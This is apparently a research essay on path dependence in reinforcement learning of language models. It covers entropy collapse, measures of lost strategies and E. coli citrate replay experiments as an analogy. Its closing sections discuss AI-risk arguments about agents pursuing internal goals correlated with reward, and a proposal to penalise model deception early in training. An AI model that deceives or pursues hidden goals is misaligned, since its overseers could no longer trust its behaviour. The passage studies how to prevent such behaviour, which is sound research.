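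The supervised experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the runs differ both in when training began and in how many examples the model saw. To isolate it, one could give the model the same 64 examples before RLVR in some runs and after it in others, then compare the final models.

### How early choices become hard to reverse

A strategy that does well early in training can remain dominant because the policy stops trying the alternatives. Cui, Zhang and colleagues tracked the entropy of 11 base models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, over 2,400 training updates. On average, 73% of the total fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 updates. Entropy then kept falling towards zero.

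They explain the fall with an approximation for a softmax policy. In a given situation s, one update of the ordinary policy gradient changes the entropy by about

−η × Cov(log π(a|s), π(a|s)A(s, a)),

where Cov is the covariance over the policy's possible actions. Entropy falls when the likely actions are also the good ones. Suppose a policy gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%, which is an entropy of 0.33. If the common answer is right, entropy falls from the start. If the rare answer is right, entropy first rises to 0.69, when the two are equally likely, and only then falls. A quick early drop is therefore what one would expect from a base model whose confident answers are mostly right.

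The researchers also found that performance R follows entropy H along the curve R = −a·e^H + b, with a and b fitted to each model and dataset. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. At zero entropy the curve reaches a maximum of b − a, which they interpret as a ceiling caused by lost exploration. A close fit can't establish that cause, because ordinary learning could raise performance and lower entropy together. Their better evidence is that two methods for limiting the updates that reduce entropy most improved final performance.

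The collapse depends partly on the training settings. PPO and GRPO limit how far an update can raise or lower the probability of a token. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* reports that adjusting the lower limit can raise entropy and prevent collapse. Cui, Zhang and colleagues note that studies with other models, or with data from other policies, found different entropy patterns.

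Falling entropy matters most when the model is almost certain of a wrong approach, because it then samples few of the answers that could correct it. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that more severe entropy collapse goes with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence is a poorer guide to its accuracy.

If most exploration happens in the first 200 updates, the tasks used in them could have an outsized influence on which behaviours training reaches. One can test this by swapping those tasks with the tasks from a later 200 updates.

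Low entropy doesn't reveal which strategies have gone. The PSRA study by Cui and colleagues followed specific ones by giving successive checkpoints the same strategy instructions. They measured how differently the model behaves with an instruction and without it, and call the fractional fall in that difference since the start δ. An instruction can lose its effect for a harmless reason, if the model now uses the strategy unprompted. To allow for this, they compute

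ι = (unprompted use now − unprompted use at the start) / (prompted use at the start − unprompted use at the start),

and treat δ − ι as the real loss.

Suppose a model initially uses a strategy on 10% of problems without the instruction and on 60% with it. Later the instruction has half its original effect, so δ is 0.5. If unprompted use has risen to 35%, ι is also 0.5, and the model has absorbed the strategy. If unprompted use is still 10%, ι is 0 and the loss is 0.5. Cui and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR led the model to absorb some strategies, while others faded before it had taken them up.

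A few demonstrations may still recover a faded strategy that the instruction no longer brings out reliably. The measurements also identify strategies by hidden states recorded at the start of training, so a strategy the model still uses could look lost if its internal representation has changed.

### Replaying the evolution of citrate use

An experiment with bacteria is the clearest model for a test of path dependence. In 1988, Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single ancestor and began growing them in identical conditions. They feed on a small amount of glucose, but the medium also contains plenty of citrate, which the ancestor could not use. After about 31,500 generations, cells in one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate.

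The twelve populations amount to one experiment with twelve seeds, and the result has two possible explanations. Citrate use may need a very rare mutation that could happen at any time, or it may become likely only after certain earlier changes. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested these explanations by restarting evolution from bacteria of different generations, using samples the laboratory had saved throughout the experiment. If the first explanation is right, citrate use should evolve equally often from every starting point.

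Citrate use rarely evolved again in replays of the E. coli experiment, according to the summary in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018). It never evolved again in bacteria from before generation 20,000, and it evolved more often in those from later generations.

Leon and colleagues then put the first mutation needed for citrate use into earlier strains. It raised fitness by 2.4% in the background where it had evolved and by about 1% in the ancestor, though the evidence for the smaller benefit is weak. It was harmful in 11 of 23 other strains, and lowered fitness by more than 20% in five of those. They conclude that selection could probably have favoured the mutation at the beginning, but other mutations with larger benefits outcompeted it. Some later strains then faced a fitness valley because the mutation had become harmful, until further mutations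 made it beneficial again.

Reinforcement learning can crowd out a strategy in the same way. Under the replicator equation, a strategy that earns 0.55 gains probability while the average return is 0.50. Once better strategies have raised the average to 0.60, it loses probability, even if practice would eventually have raised its return to 0.90.

*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) questions whether the absence of citrate users in the other eleven populations shows that their evolution depended on history. The replays are stronger evidence because they compare starting points directly, but they apply only to the conditions in which they were run. Stronger selection for citrate use would be equivalent to changing the reward in reinforcement learning.

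Researchers could run such replays on a language model by saving checkpoints throughout training, restarting training from each one with 20 new seeds, and counting how often a behaviour appears. Every restart should run for the same length of time, because longer runs would have more chance to find the behaviour. A count of zero would need careful interpretation, since a behaviour that appears in 14% of restarts would still be absent from all 20 about 5% of the time.

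### From the highest score to the outcome

People who worry about advanced AI sometimes predict the result of training from the reward alone. They argue that training selects for high scores, so it will produce the kind of agent that would score highest, perhaps one that pursues an internal goal closely correlated with the reward.

The first premise concerns the best score, which several very different agents may share. On some of Yu and colleagues' tasks, a model that used its reasoning could not score higher than one that ignored it. When agents tie, which one training produces depends on the starting model or chance. The comparison must also use the rewards and tasks that occur in training, because an advantage on other tasks does not affect the updates.

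The second premise, that training selects for high scores, is true only of behaviour that the policy tries, and a very rare strategy may never appear during a run. If the strategy does appear, it must also score higher than the usual one on the questions where the policy tries it. If it does better on only one question in 100 and ties on the rest, the other 99 provide no evidence in its favour.

The argument also assumes, often without its supporters saying so, that training can follow a route from the current policy to the better one. In an online discussion, one participant objected that the outcome depends on which models lie nearby in parameter space. If all the neighbours of a high-scoring agent score badly, there may be no path to it. They also suggested that, of two agents with equal scores, training is less likely to reach the one whose slightly less competent versions do very badly.

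Another participant compared training to a tree, in which each step rules out more destinations. Fish could evolve into humans or orcas, but orcas can't evolve into humans. The reply was that evolution and reinforcement learning don't just narrow the possibilities but can also open up new ones. In evolution, new variants keep appearing, old traits evolve again, and a changing environment can favour something that previously failed. In reinforcement learning, the data change as the policy changes.

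The argument that many routes are open is stronger still for a large pretrained model that explores broadly. Gan and Isola found many improved models close to the pretrained weights of large networks, and Prakash and Buvanesh showed that training on easier problems can help a model learn a task it had never solved. Instructions and demonstrations can also make a rare strategy common enough to learn. These findings support the argument for behaviour that the model already shows occasionally and that earns more reward with each improvement. They support it much less when an agent needs many coordinated habits that earn reward only once all of them are in place.

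The original objector also made a practical suggestion, which they called speculative. If early training can determine which behaviours are reachable later, developers might penalise detectable deception before a model becomes good at it, and do some of their fine-tuning on human feedback early in pretraining. This assumes that honest habits in a weak model persist as it becomes more capable. A third participant pointed out that a very weak model produces little that people can usefully judge. The suggestion could be tested by giving the same honesty training early in some runs and late in others, with several seeds for each order, and comparing how often the final models deceive.
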